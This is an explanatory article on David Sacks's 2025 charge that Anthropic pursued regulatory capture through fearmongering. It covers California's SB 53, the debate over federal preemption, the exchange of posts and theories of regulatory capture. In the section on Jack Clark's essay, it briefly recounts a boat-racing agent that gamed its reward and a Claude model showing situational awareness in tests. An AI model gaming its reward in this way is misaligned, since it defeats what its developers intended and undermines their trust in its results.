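# David Sacks's accusation that Anthropic uses fearmongering for regulatory capture

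## Who David Sacks and Anthropic are, and how AI was regulated in 2025

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on artificial intelligence (AI) and cryptocurrency, accused the AI company Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture. Regulatory capture means shaping public rules to serve a regulated firm or industry at the expense of the public or rivals. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a wave of state AI laws that he said was hurting startups, and for promoting "woke AI", the Trump administration's name for AI that it says has left-wing ideology built into its answers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a rebuttal on 21 October 2025. The two men have continued the argument through 2026. That year Sacks left his White House post, and Anthropic went public at a price that made it one of the world's most valuable companies.

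### Sacks and his two offices

Sacks made his career in Silicon Valley. He was chief operating officer of the payments company PayPal and founded Yammer, a workplace messaging service that Microsoft bought for $1.2 billion in 2012. In 2017 he co-founded Craft Ventures, which invests in young technology companies. He also co-hosts the podcast *All-In*, where he has repeated some of his criticism of Anthropic.

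Sacks's formal title from January 2025 was Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, but nearly everyone called him the "AI czar". He served part-time as a "special government employee", which limited him to 130 days of work in any 12 months, and he remained a partner at Craft Ventures. *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* (Weiss, 2025) reported that he and the firm had sold more than $200 million in crypto holdings since Trump picked him for the job.

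Sacks's post gave him real influence over federal AI policy, even if it was part-time. In his order of 23 January 2025, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump told Sacks and two other senior officials to draw up a national AI action plan within 180 days. They also had to review everything federal agencies had done under President Biden's 2023 AI order, which Trump had revoked, and identify whatever stood in the way of American "global AI dominance". Sacks was therefore helping to write federal AI policy when he made his accusation in October 2025. That December, in another order (Federal Register, 2025), Trump gave him a say in which state AI laws the Justice Department should challenge in court, and told him to draft, with the president's science adviser, a proposal for Congress to override such laws.

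His second office, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, is much weaker, because the council advises the president and cannot make rules. Trump set up the council on the same day in January 2025, and his order automatically made the special adviser on AI and crypto a co-chair (Federal Register, *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*, 2025). The council had no outside members until March 2026, when the White House listed the first thirteen, with Sacks and Michael Kratsios as co-chairs (*President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors*, 2026). Almost all thirteen are current or former chief executives of major technology companies (Taylor, *White House Announces PCAST Members*, 2026).

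Sacks announced on 26 March 2026 that his time as a special government employee had ended and that he would stay on as the council's co-chair, Bose reported for Reuters. He has since spoken about Anthropic as an outside adviser, including in a July 2026 podcast appearance covered by ChinaTechNews.com's *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) and in a September interview, where he said of fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic". Journalists have described his role in this period differently. CBS News' article on the September interview, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), calls him "top Trump adviser on AI", while Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026), from the same week, calls him the former czar. The confusion should have ended on 4 October, when Trump gave the czar's role to his director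 of national intelligence, according to NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026).

### Anthropic

Former employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in January 2021 after disagreements over AI safety. They included Amodei, who had been OpenAI's vice president of research, and Jack Clark, a former technology journalist who had run policy at OpenAI. Clark was Anthropic's head of policy in 2025, and one of his essays provoked Sacks's October post. Anthropic sells access to Claude, a family of large language models, which are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to write, answer questions and produce computer code.

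Anthropic has also warned, since before it had much to sell, that advanced AI could endanger humanity, yet it builds the technology itself. A company in that position will always attract some suspicion, because it would gain an advantage if its warnings led to rules that its rivals found harder to meet than it did.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a public purpose stated in its charter. A separate trust with no financial stake in the company elects a majority of the board. In Anthropic's October 2025 rebuttal, Amodei cited this legal form and the mission that goes with it as a reason the company speaks up on policy. The legal form is weak evidence about Anthropic's motives either way, because directors still have a lot of room to pursue revenue, and many companies without such a charter lobby for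 policies that benefit the public.

Anthropic's size matters to the dispute because Sacks's accusation is about a big firm and its small rivals. Amodei said in October 2025 that Anthropic's revenue run rate was $7 billion, up from $1 billion nine months earlier. A run rate scales recent revenue up to a full year, so this doesn't mean Anthropic had earned $7 billion. In November 2026 Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq, selling 980 million shares at $83 each, a price that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The shares closed their first day at $97.

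### What makes a model a "frontier" model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Capability is hard to measure, and legislators need a test that a company can apply to itself, preferably before it releases a model, so they count the arithmetic operations used in training instead. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting a very large number of numerical parameters, called weights, to improve its outputs, and each adjustment requires multiplications and additions. One such operation is a FLOP (short for floating-point operation). The total number of FLOPs used in training is a rough guide to how powerful the finished model will be, and the developer knows that total in advance because it is paying for the chips.

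California's SB 53, the 2025 law at the centre of much of this dispute, defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A single chip performing a thousand trillion operations a second would need roughly 3,200 years to do that many, so companies train such models on tens of thousands of chips at once. The total includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties. It must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model.

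Amodei described SB 53 as exempting every company below $500 million in revenue, which is nearly right. Smaller companies are exempt only from the heavier duties. If they train a model using more than 10^26 operations, they still have to publish a short transparency report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Very few companies are in that position, because a training run of that size is hard to afford on modest revenue.

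The European Union's AI Act has a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25. Both thresholds are fixed, so more models exceed them every year as training computation grows. The research group Epoch AI avoids this problem in its database, *Data on AI Models*, by defining frontier models as those in the top ten by training computation when they were released. In one count, Epoch AI found 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimated to be at or above 10^25. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. A rule that covers only a few very large companies when it passes could therefore cover much smaller ones a few years later if nobody updates it. California's legislators seem to have anticipated this, since their law requires a state department to recommend each year, from January 2027, whether to change the definitions.

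An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, or trained parameters, so that anyone can download it, run it on their own machines and modify it. Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights and instead sells access to the model. Many startups build on open-weight models because that is far cheaper than training a model from scratch. In the July podcast, Sacks gave the example of the coding company Cursor, which further trained a Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K2.5, on its own data.

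### Preemption, and why the states went first

Under the US Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law overrides conflicting state law, which is called preemption. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), a primer for members of Congress, separates express preemption, where Congress writes the override into a statute, from implied preemption, where courts infer it. Courts may infer it because federal rules already cover the whole field, because nobody could obey both laws at once, or because the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. Every kind of preemption requires some federal law, and in 2025 there was hardly any on AI.

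The 2025 proposal in Congress to bar states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, usually called the moratorium, was unusual. The Center for American Progress (2025), a think tank that opposes both preemption and a moratorium, explains that preemption replaces state law with federal law, whereas a moratorium temporarily suspends the states' authority and need not put anything in its place. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) reviews a century of earlier technologies, from aviation to genetically modified food, and finds that Congress does not typically preempt state law without supplying a federal rule.

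Their history also helps explain the deadlock. They found that federal rules tend to arrive when people who want regulation can make a deal with an industry that fears many state rules more than one national rule. The moratorium offered supporters of regulation nothing in return. The Senate rejected it in July 2025, and another attempt failed that autumn, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025). Congress still had not enacted a comprehensive framework by April 2026, according to Center Forward's *Navigating a National Patchwork* (2026).

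Fu and Phillips-Robins cite a count of 107 AI laws passed in 41 states in 2024, and Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) reports that all 50 states introduced AI bills in 2025 and 38 adopted some. These totals make state regulation look more extensive than it was. A large share of the 2024 laws dealt with AI-generated sexual imagery or with AI in political advertising, and many only set up a study group or funded research. Only Colorado had a sweeping law on how companies develop and use AI for decisions about things like jobs and housing, and its legislators had already postponed it. California's governor vetoed an ambitious bill on frontier models in 2024 and signed the narrower SB 53 on 29 September 2025, about two weeks before Sacks made his accusation.

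### Where the administration and Anthropic stood

The administration made its fullest case against all this activity in the December 2025 order. Trump argued that the United States is racing its adversaries (chiefly China) for supremacy in AI, that American companies can win only if they are free of cumbersome regulation, and that state lawmaking creates a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" that is hardest on startups. He added that some state laws push ideological bias into models. He called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and, until Congress passes one, for suing states and threatening to withhold some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House followed up with a framework for Congress. According to lawsnap's *Federal AI Preemption Sounds Simple But the Exceptions Won't Be*, the framework would override state regulation of AI development, which would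 presumably include SB 53, but leave matters such as child safety and fraud to the states.

In the October statement, Amodei agreed that a uniform federal approach is preferable to a patchwork of state laws, and wrote that he had proposed one himself. Anthropic supported SB 53 in the meantime because, he wrote, "AI is moving so fast that we can't wait for Congress to act". It opposed the moratorium because that would have blocked state laws without offering a federal alternative.

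The two sides disagree more about China. Amodei thinks selling advanced US chips to China is a serious risk to the American lead, while one state law for the largest companies is a minor one. As adviser, Sacks presided over a loosening of the Biden-era limits on those chip sales.

In September 2025, just before SB 53 became law, Fu and Phillips-Robins judged that the feared chaos of conflicting state rules had not materialised, and that the few state bills aimed at frontier developers mostly asked for similar kinds of transparency. That weakens the administration's claim of urgency, at least for that year. But they also thought the case for federal rules was strongest for the development of large models, which SB 53 regulates, because it is a national industry and the federal government has expertise there that no state can match. SB 53 leaves some room for federal rules to take over. If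 a federal standard for reporting safety incidents is at least as strict as California's, the state can let companies follow the federal one instead.

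## What Sacks said in October 2025 and what prompted it

Sacks made his accusation in a two-sentence post on X on 14 October 2025, replying to an essay by Jack Clark. Anthropic and the White House had disagreed about state AI laws since at least May, and several of the complaints Sacks raised that week dated from the spring.

### The quarrel before October

The disagreement became public on 30 May, when the news site Semafor published Albergotti's *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (2025). The One Big Beautiful Bill was Trump's tax and spending package, which then contained the moratorium. Two unnamed people told Albergotti that Anthropic was lobbying members of Congress to vote against the bill. One of Anthropic's advisers had also opposed a deal that would let Gulf states import hundreds of thousands of advanced American AI chips. White House staff working on AI had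 come to see the company as an obstacle. They complained about its hiring of former Biden officials and about Amodei's prediction that AI would wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

Large companies often lobby against bills, but Anthropic's lobbying stood out because most technology executives were trying to win the new administration's favour, including those who disliked some of its policies. Albergotti doubted that Anthropic's effort would matter much, since he expected the provision to face difficulty in Congress and the courts anyway. A month later, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

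At about the same time, Sacks and his co-hosts attacked Anthropic at length on *All-In*. They suggested that the company timed its warnings to suit its fundraising. They also said it was part of a network with former Biden officials, Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds a lot of work on AI safety, and the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. They said the network was using fear to bring AI under government control and fill it with left-wing values. On X, Sacks called the network the "AI Existential Risk Industrial Complex". The hosts accepted in the episode that AI poses an existential risk, meaning one that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, but they objected to how loudly people were raising the alarm and to what they thought those people wanted in return.

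Discussion of Sacks's theory of a network continued after the October exchange. In November, Fortune (2025) covered researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt's argument that a small circle of donors connected to effective altruism had put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI. Open Philanthropy, which she named as by far the largest donor, rejected the suggestion that it was spreading science-fiction gloom.

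Amodei argued against the moratorium in the *New York Times* on 5 June. According to The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*, he granted that its supporters had understandable motives but called a ten-year ban "far too blunt an instrument". The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* reproduces his argument that AI could fundamentally change the world within two years and nobody could say what it would be doing in ten, so a ban with no federal plan would be "the worst of both worlds". Reuters' *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* (2025) reported that he asked the White House and Congress to write a federal transparency standard for AI companies instead.

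That argument depends largely on a forecast. If AI will transform the world within a couple of years, going ten years without state rules is an enormous gamble. Waiting for Congress is less risky if progress is slower. Much of the disagreement between Sacks and Amodei over state laws follows from their different views of how fast and how dangerous AI would become.

On 8 September Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, then still a bill, writing that advances in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It preferred SB 53 to SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed in 2024, because SB 53 relied on disclosure and did not tell developers which technical measures to use. Anthropic argued that companies might cut back their voluntary safety work to keep up with competitors, and that a legal duty to disclose would stop this. It also asked for more detail about how companies test their models and for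 regulators to have the power to update the rules.

Anthropic's critics could also use one of its arguments for SB 53, that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". Supporters can take this to mean that the law is easy to comply with. But it also suggests that Anthropic gave up very little by backing the bill, while any rival without such practices would have to spend money to adopt them. The biggest rivals were already publishing similar safety policies, and they still didn't endorse the bill. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support it publicly, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. OpenAI said only after the bill had passed that it could "live with it".

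Relations between Anthropic and the administration were mixed during these months. In July the Defense Department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and Amodei spoke with Trump at an energy and AI summit in Pennsylvania. Amodei did not attend a White House dinner for technology leaders in September, and Anthropic confirmed that he was never invited. Some coverage, including Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*, treated his absence as a sign of distance.

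### 13 October: Clark's essay

Clark gave a talk at The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley, and published the text, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), in his newsletter on Monday 13 October. It starts with a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. Clark argues that with AI, people have turned on the light and found that the creatures are real. He describes AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", a phrase that journalists quoted all week.

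The optimism in the title is about how far the technology will go. Clark had watched AI systems improve for a decade as companies trained them with more and more computing power, and he saw no technical barrier ahead. He thinks of the systems as grown more than designed, because developers set up the conditions for training and get something whose inner workings they don't fully understand. As a sign of where this was leading, he pointed to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released the month before. In tests it showed a marked increase in "situational awareness", meaning it sometimes acted as if it knew it was an AI system. Clark found this behaviour frightening whether or not such a system is conscious, because nobody could fully explain or predict it.

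Clark gave two main reasons for being afraid. One was that AI systems pursue goals that can differ from what their makers intended. He and Amodei had written about an early example at OpenAI in 2016, when they trained a program by trial and error to play a boat-racing game. The program learned to circle the same spot, hitting the same targets and repeatedly setting its boat on fire, because this scored more than finishing the race. Clark saw the same problem in a language model that developers reward for seeming helpful. His other reason was that AI was starting to help build its successors. He said that AI did not yet improve itself, but that it was writing significant pieces of the code used to train later systems. He could not rule out that a future system would have preferences about how its successor should turn out.

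Clark devoted much less of the essay to what he wanted governments to do. He thought people in AI should spend less time promoting their own theories of disaster and more time listening to unions, religious leaders and the public. People worried about jobs should then force the companies to share economic data, he wrote, and people worried about AI with the wrong goals should "force us to publish details on this".

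Some of Clark's remarks could be read as evidence of a lobbying strategy. He wanted many more people to hear what AI companies were worried about. He expected public debate to open the way to "far more drastic policy changes", and said that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things". He also questioned his opponents' motives, saying that some people were spending "tremendous amounts of money" to persuade the public that AI is only a tool. But the demands he listed were for disclosure, and they applied to his own company. He did not call for licences or for limits on who may build AI, and he never mentioned SB 53, California or state laws.

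### 14 and 15 October: Sacks's post and Clark's reply

Sacks shared Clark's post the next day and wrote, "Anthropic is running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." In *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, Pietsch (2025) reported for Bloomberg that day that Sacks then called Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

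Sacks began the second sentence with "It", which journalists read in two ways. Pietsch took it to mean Anthropic, while CNBC, in a story that Newsio (2025) republished, took it to mean the fearmongering. On CNBC's reading, Sacks was blaming a climate of fear that many people had contributed to, which is a much easier claim to defend. Pietsch's reading is more natural, because Anthropic is the subject of the previous sentence, and it also appears in most other coverage.

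Clark had not written about state laws, so the essay cannot fully explain the post. Bloomberg's coverage treated Anthropic's support for SB 53 as a catalyst, according to eWeek's *White House and Anthropic Clash Over AI Regulation*, which fits the timing, since the governor had signed the bill two weeks earlier. However, the blogger thezvi wrote in *AI #138 Part 2* that Sacks had praised SB 53 only a week before the post as a good candidate for a national framework. Thezvi is not a neutral source, as he accuses Sacks throughout the piece of lying. But if he is right about the praise, Sacks had little objection to what SB 53 requires, and his complaint was about states making the rules.

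Clark replied on X in a friendly tone. He wrote that working with startups had changed Anthropic's views on regulation and taught the company that simple rules would help everyone, "especially if you include a threshold to protect startups". He compared transparency rules to the labels on food and medicine. He thought the federal government was best placed to make them, and said Anthropic had backed SB 53 as a light law that would produce useful evidence for later federal rules. He also warned that without sensible rules now, AI could end up with the kind of restrictive, reactive regulation that nuclear power got. He offered twice to work with Sacks. Most of the reply was about startups and federal rules, and he did not defend the fear he had expressed in his essay.

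Clark was blunter with Bloomberg, calling the attack "perplexing". He said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas and had "a slightly different view" in a few. He also found it "very bizarre" that other companies were not voicing their disagreements in the same way.

### 16 October: "a foe of the Trump administration"

In a Bloomberg opinion column on 15 October, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, Lee (2025) wrote that Sacks's post had "intensified a frustration that has been building for months". Sacks replied on Thursday 16 October, according to CNBC, objecting to the idea that the administration was targeting the company. Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* also places the reply "a couple of days" after his first post.

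"Nothing could be further from the truth," Sacks wrote, pointing out that the White House had recently approved Claude for use across the government. He argued that Anthropic had made it a media strategy to present itself as "a foe of the Trump administration", and that it should not "whine to the media" about being a target when officials had only expressed a policy disagreement. As examples, he listed Amodei's comparison of Trump to a "feudal warlord" during the 2024 campaign, the company's opinion pieces against the moratorium and against parts of the administration's chip policy, and its Biden-era hires.

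The approval of Claude is decent evidence that the White House was not trying to drive Anthropic out of government work that autumn. Two days earlier, Sacks had accused Anthropic of manipulating the law for commercial gain. In the rest of this post he accused it of political hostility instead, and hostility would be a strange commercial choice for a company that sells to the government. Most of his examples matched what White House staff had told Semafor's sources in May, so Clark's essay looks more like the occasion for the attack than its cause.

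### Others join in

Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI who worked under Sacks and co-wrote the administration's AI action plan, shared one of Sacks's posts that week and added that the AI safety lobby had traditionally allied itself with the left and was angry about losing influence. He accused safety groups of exploiting their influence in California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

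Krishnan explains more clearly than Sacks how one state law could have national effects. Most of the leading American AI companies are based in California, and a developer can't easily follow one set of safety procedures for Californians and another for everybody else. Krishnan also asked the safety organisations some fair questions: how many of their employees think the chance of an AI catastrophe is below 10%, and why so many forecasts of AI progress depend on funders such as Open Philanthropy. Even thezvi, who disagreed with much of what Krishnan wrote, held it up as a better way to argue than Sacks's.

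The investor Keith Rabois, whose husband works in the administration, questioned Anthropic's sincerity. He wrote that if the company believed its own rhetoric about safety, it could shut down and lobby afterwards. His argument only works if closing Anthropic would make AI safer, and the company's competitors would presumably carry on. Some people outside Anthropic defended Clark. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon wrote that "it's obvious they are sincere", which is slightly more persuasive coming from someone at Anthropic's main rival.

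Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) pointed out on 16 October that both camps could be accused of hypocrisy. Sacks complained about regulatory capture, though he and several White House colleagues came from the wealthy world of technology investing. Anthropic expressed fear of AI while raising and spending billions to advance it.

### 20 October: Hoffman and "Woke AI"

On Monday 20 October Reid Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder and major Democratic donor, defended Anthropic on X as "one of the good guys". He is also a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock, which he said had invested in Anthropic, so he had both financial and political reasons to defend the company. He named Microsoft, Google and OpenAI among the other companies trying to deploy AI responsibly. He left out Elon Musk's xAI and complained about unnamed labs whose bots "sometimes go full-fascist".

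Sacks replied by calling Hoffman "the leading funder of lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump", and Musk agreed, writing "Indeed". Hoffman said Sacks had clearly not read the post and offered to have a professional conversation about AI. The exchange had little to do with whether Anthropic was capturing regulators.

Sacks then made a new accusation, writing that the real issue was Anthropic's agenda to "backdoor Woke AI" and other AI rules through Democratic-led states such as California, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. 404 Media took him to be referring to Anthropic's support for SB 53 and its opposition to the moratorium, which would have blocked such state laws. But SB 53 is about catastrophic risks, such as accidents or attacks that kill large numbers of people. It doesn't cover the political slant of a chatbot's answers, so "Woke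 AI" could only describe other state laws.

### 21 October: Amodei's statement

Amodei responded in a long statement on Anthropic's website the next day, Tuesday 21 October (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official*, 2025). He referred only to "a recent uptick in inaccurate claims about Anthropic's policy stances" and did not name Sacks. The only administration official he quoted at length was Vice President JD Vance, who had said that AI would probably both help and hurt people and that policy should maximise the good. Amodei opened by agreeing with Vance and closed by saying the remark "perfectly captures our view".

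Between those two passages the statement has three parts, each under its own heading:

- Anthropic's agreement with the Trump administration on important areas of AI policy, with a list of contracts, events and hires.
- Its preference for a national AI standard, where Amodei explained the company's support for SB 53 and denied wanting to harm startups.
- Political bias in AI models, which he called a challenge for the whole industry.

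The statement drew different reactions. Nolan thought Amodei had used Vance's words against the White House's own AI adviser. 404 Media accused Amodei of grovelling to Trump and suggested he mainly wanted to calm investors. Axios observed that Anthropic had kept all its earlier positions but was under pressure to do damage control. Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* presented the statement more neutrally, as a renewed offer to cooperate.

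Amodei left the charge of fearmongering, which Clark's essay had provoked, almost unanswered. He did not mention the essay or use the words "regulatory capture", and he did not argue that Anthropic's warnings about AI are accurate. Instead, he defended the company's policies and products. That was probably sensible if he wanted better relations with the White House, since an argument about whether AI might kill everyone would have kept the quarrel going.

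### Five claims in one accusation

Sacks spread his case over several short posts, and it contains five claims that could be true or false separately:

1. Anthropic's warnings about AI are exaggerated or insincere.
2. Those warnings lead legislators to pass laws.
3. Anthropic is the main cause of the wave of state AI laws.
4. The laws hurt startups and help Anthropic.
5. Anthropic also has an ideological aim, which is to bring "woke AI" in through states run by Democrats.

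"Fear-mongering" can mean exaggeration or insincerity, and these are different: people can be honestly wrong about a danger, or talk up a real one for selfish reasons. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, took Sacks's core claim to be that the talk of safety is merely a commercial tactic, and rejected it because he judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". But their sincerity would neither show that they are right about AI nor clear Anthropic of hypocrisy. Albergotti quoted the AI safety commentator Liron Shapira, who accepts that Anthropic's employees are sincerely worried but still thinks the company does harm, because building AI while warning about it makes it seem acceptable for anybody to build AI.

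Sacks's claim that Anthropic is "principally responsible" is hard to prove. Anthropic openly supported one important state law, but that falls far short of showing that it was the main cause of dozens of others, many of them on subjects such as sexual deepfakes. Sacks would also need to show that legislators acted because of Anthropic's warnings, rather than for their own reasons or in response to worried voters. Even then, this would be regulatory capture only if the resulting laws served Anthropic at the expense of its rivals or the public. Sacks said in his posts that the laws damage startups, but he only implied that they benefit Anthropic, by using the phrase "regulatory capture".

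The ideological claim needs separate evidence, because a company trying to weaken its competitors would not necessarily support the same laws as one trying to spread left-wing values, though Anthropic could be doing both. Amodei's answer did not quite address this claim. He cited studies of political bias in Claude's answers, but Sacks had accused Anthropic of using state legislation to impose "Woke AI", which a company could in principle do even if its own chatbot were politically neutral.

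## What regulatory capture means and what the charge must show

Scholars have argued about regulatory capture for more than fifty years and still define it in different ways. Sacks's charge is much easier to prove under some definitions than others. The loosest definition covers almost any company that lobbies successfully, while the strictest requires slightly more evidence than even the standard textbook case provides.

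### Stigler's theory

Most accounts of regulatory capture start with *The theory of economic regulation*, a 1971 article by George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago. Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and is designed and run mainly for the industry's benefit. He was attacking the view that governments regulate to protect the public. He never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out, although people now associate the idea with him more than with anyone else.

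Stigler listed four things an industry might want from the state: cash, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products (butter producers would like to suppress margarine), and help with fixing prices. He thought an industry would often prefer entry control to cash, because newcomers would claim a share of any subsidy. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if they served two or more and so competed with the railways. Sacks also accuses Anthropic of seeking to control entry, through rules that will keep startups out.

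Stigler also noticed that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. When the US government handed out oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries got quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input and the largest got 3.8%. If legislators tend to go easy on small firms anyway, a law's exemption for startups is weak evidence that a large company supporting the law is being generous.

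An obvious weakness of Stigler's theory is the phrase "as a rule", an overclaim that a critique on the economics site ProMarket lists first among the article's faults. Some regulation clearly protects people, and a theory that assumes otherwise can't help anyone decide whether a particular law is an example of capture.

### A stricter definition

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that people allege capture far more often than they prove it. They define it as regulation that consistently or repeatedly moves away from the public interest and toward the interests of the regulated industry, through the industry's own "intent and action". Anyone who alleges capture should therefore:

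- say what the public interest is, in a form that evidence or argument could overturn;
- show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest;
- show that the industry intended this, and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

On this view, showing that a company benefits from a rule is not enough to prove capture. A company can profit from a good rule, or by luck. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll, who observed that all regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners is virtually certain to find some.

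Evidence of motive does not prove capture either. In 1892 the railway lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would gradually take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have since quoted his letter as evidence that the railways captured their regulator, but Carpenter and Moss reply that it shows only what one man with a stake in the outcome predicted. Clark's remark that a crisis would give policymakers "air cover" likewise shows that he hoped for ambitious policy, but not that any legislator acted on his hopes or that the policy would favour Anthropic.

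This test is very demanding. Carpenter and Moss think the airline board probably comes closest to passing it, but even there they consider proof of the airlines' own role elusive. They accept that the test will miss some real cases, since companies rarely write down that they want to twist a law. They made it strict because they think false alarms are currently a bigger problem than missed cases.

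Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. In weak capture, the industry makes a regulation less useful, but the public is still better off with it than without it. In strong capture, the public would be better off scrapping the regulation or replacing it completely. So even if Sacks proved that Anthropic had captured a state law, he would need a further argument to justify stopping states from enforcing AI laws at all. An industry can also capture policy by getting rules weakened or removed, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. They give federal preemption of state rules as one method, so opponents of state AI laws can also be accused of capture.

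Other scholars leave intent out. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), require only a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó's broad definition, quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), covers any process through which special interests affect state intervention. Under Dal Bó's definition, Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 would count as capture if it helped the bill pass, and so would a rival's success in weakening the bill. The definition is therefore too broad to help much in deciding whether Anthropic did anything wrong.

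### Lobbying, raising rivals' costs, and "bootleggers and Baptists"

People often confuse regulatory capture with three other ideas. The simplest is lobbying, which means trying to influence policy, whether or not the result is good for the public. A company that persuades legislators to pass a good law has lobbied, but that isn't capture. Wei and colleagues stress that some industry participation is desirable, especially in AI, because companies know things about their systems that regulators don't.

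Raising rivals' costs is a business strategy that may or may not involve the government. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) compared it with predatory pricing, where a firm sells at a loss to drive competitors out and hopes to make the money back later. A firm that raises its competitors' costs can increase its own price or market share immediately. It can, for example, get suppliers to refuse to deal with a competitor, or it can use regulation. Salop and Scheffman note that a mandatory product standard "may exclude rivals while being virtually costless to the predator".

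They modelled a dominant firm surrounded by small ones. The strategy is profitable if it raises the price the dominant firm can charge at its existing output by more than it raises that firm's average cost. How far the price rises depends mainly on the small firms' marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit) and on how easily customers can go without the product. A rule that adds to the cost of every sale can therefore push up prices even if no firm leaves the market. A one-off or annual cost, such as writing a safety report, doesn't work this way because it is the same however much a company sells. Such a cost helps the dominant firm only if the cost is large enough to drive out some competitors or stop new ones from starting.

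The third idea comes from Bruce Yandle, an economist who was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission when he published it in 1983. While reviewing proposed regulations in the 1970s, he had been surprised to find that companies sometimes wanted to keep costly rules. He explained this in *Bootleggers and Baptists* using the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because they sell more illegal alcohol when the legal sellers are closed. The Baptists are sincere, and the bootleggers don't need to deceive them or even talk to them.

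This theory fits AI well in some respects. After Sam Altman of OpenAI and Microsoft called for AI licensing, Reason applied it to them and suggested that Altman might be both a Baptist and a bootlegger. Anthropic could also be both, because it warns about a danger and competes with the companies the resulting rules would cover. But Yandle's theory only explains why certain rules get enough support to pass. Closing bars on Sundays could be good or bad policy regardless of how much bootleggers make from it.

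### A fixed cost with and without an exemption

A safety rule could hurt startups more than large companies. Suppose a law requires every AI company to test its models and publish reports, and that this costs $1 million a year whatever the company's size. A startup with $5 million in revenue would spend 20% of it on compliance, while a company with $50 billion would spend 0.002%. The startup might have to employ several fewer engineers or not launch at all.

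Now suppose legislators exempt every company with less than $500 million in revenue:

| Invented company | Annual revenue | Share of revenue spent, no exemption | Share of revenue spent, with exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup | $5 million | 20% | 0% |
| Company at the threshold | $500 million | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Giant | $50 billion | 0.002% | 0.002% |

The exemption spares the startup a cost that the giant has to pay, so the law slightly favours the startup. The company at the threshold still pays 100 times as much as the giant relative to revenue, but 0.2% of revenue is unlikely to put anybody out of business. If compliance instead cost $50 million a year, the company at the threshold would spend 10% of its revenue and the giant 0.1%. Startups would still be exempt, but a company about to outgrow the exemption would have a serious problem.

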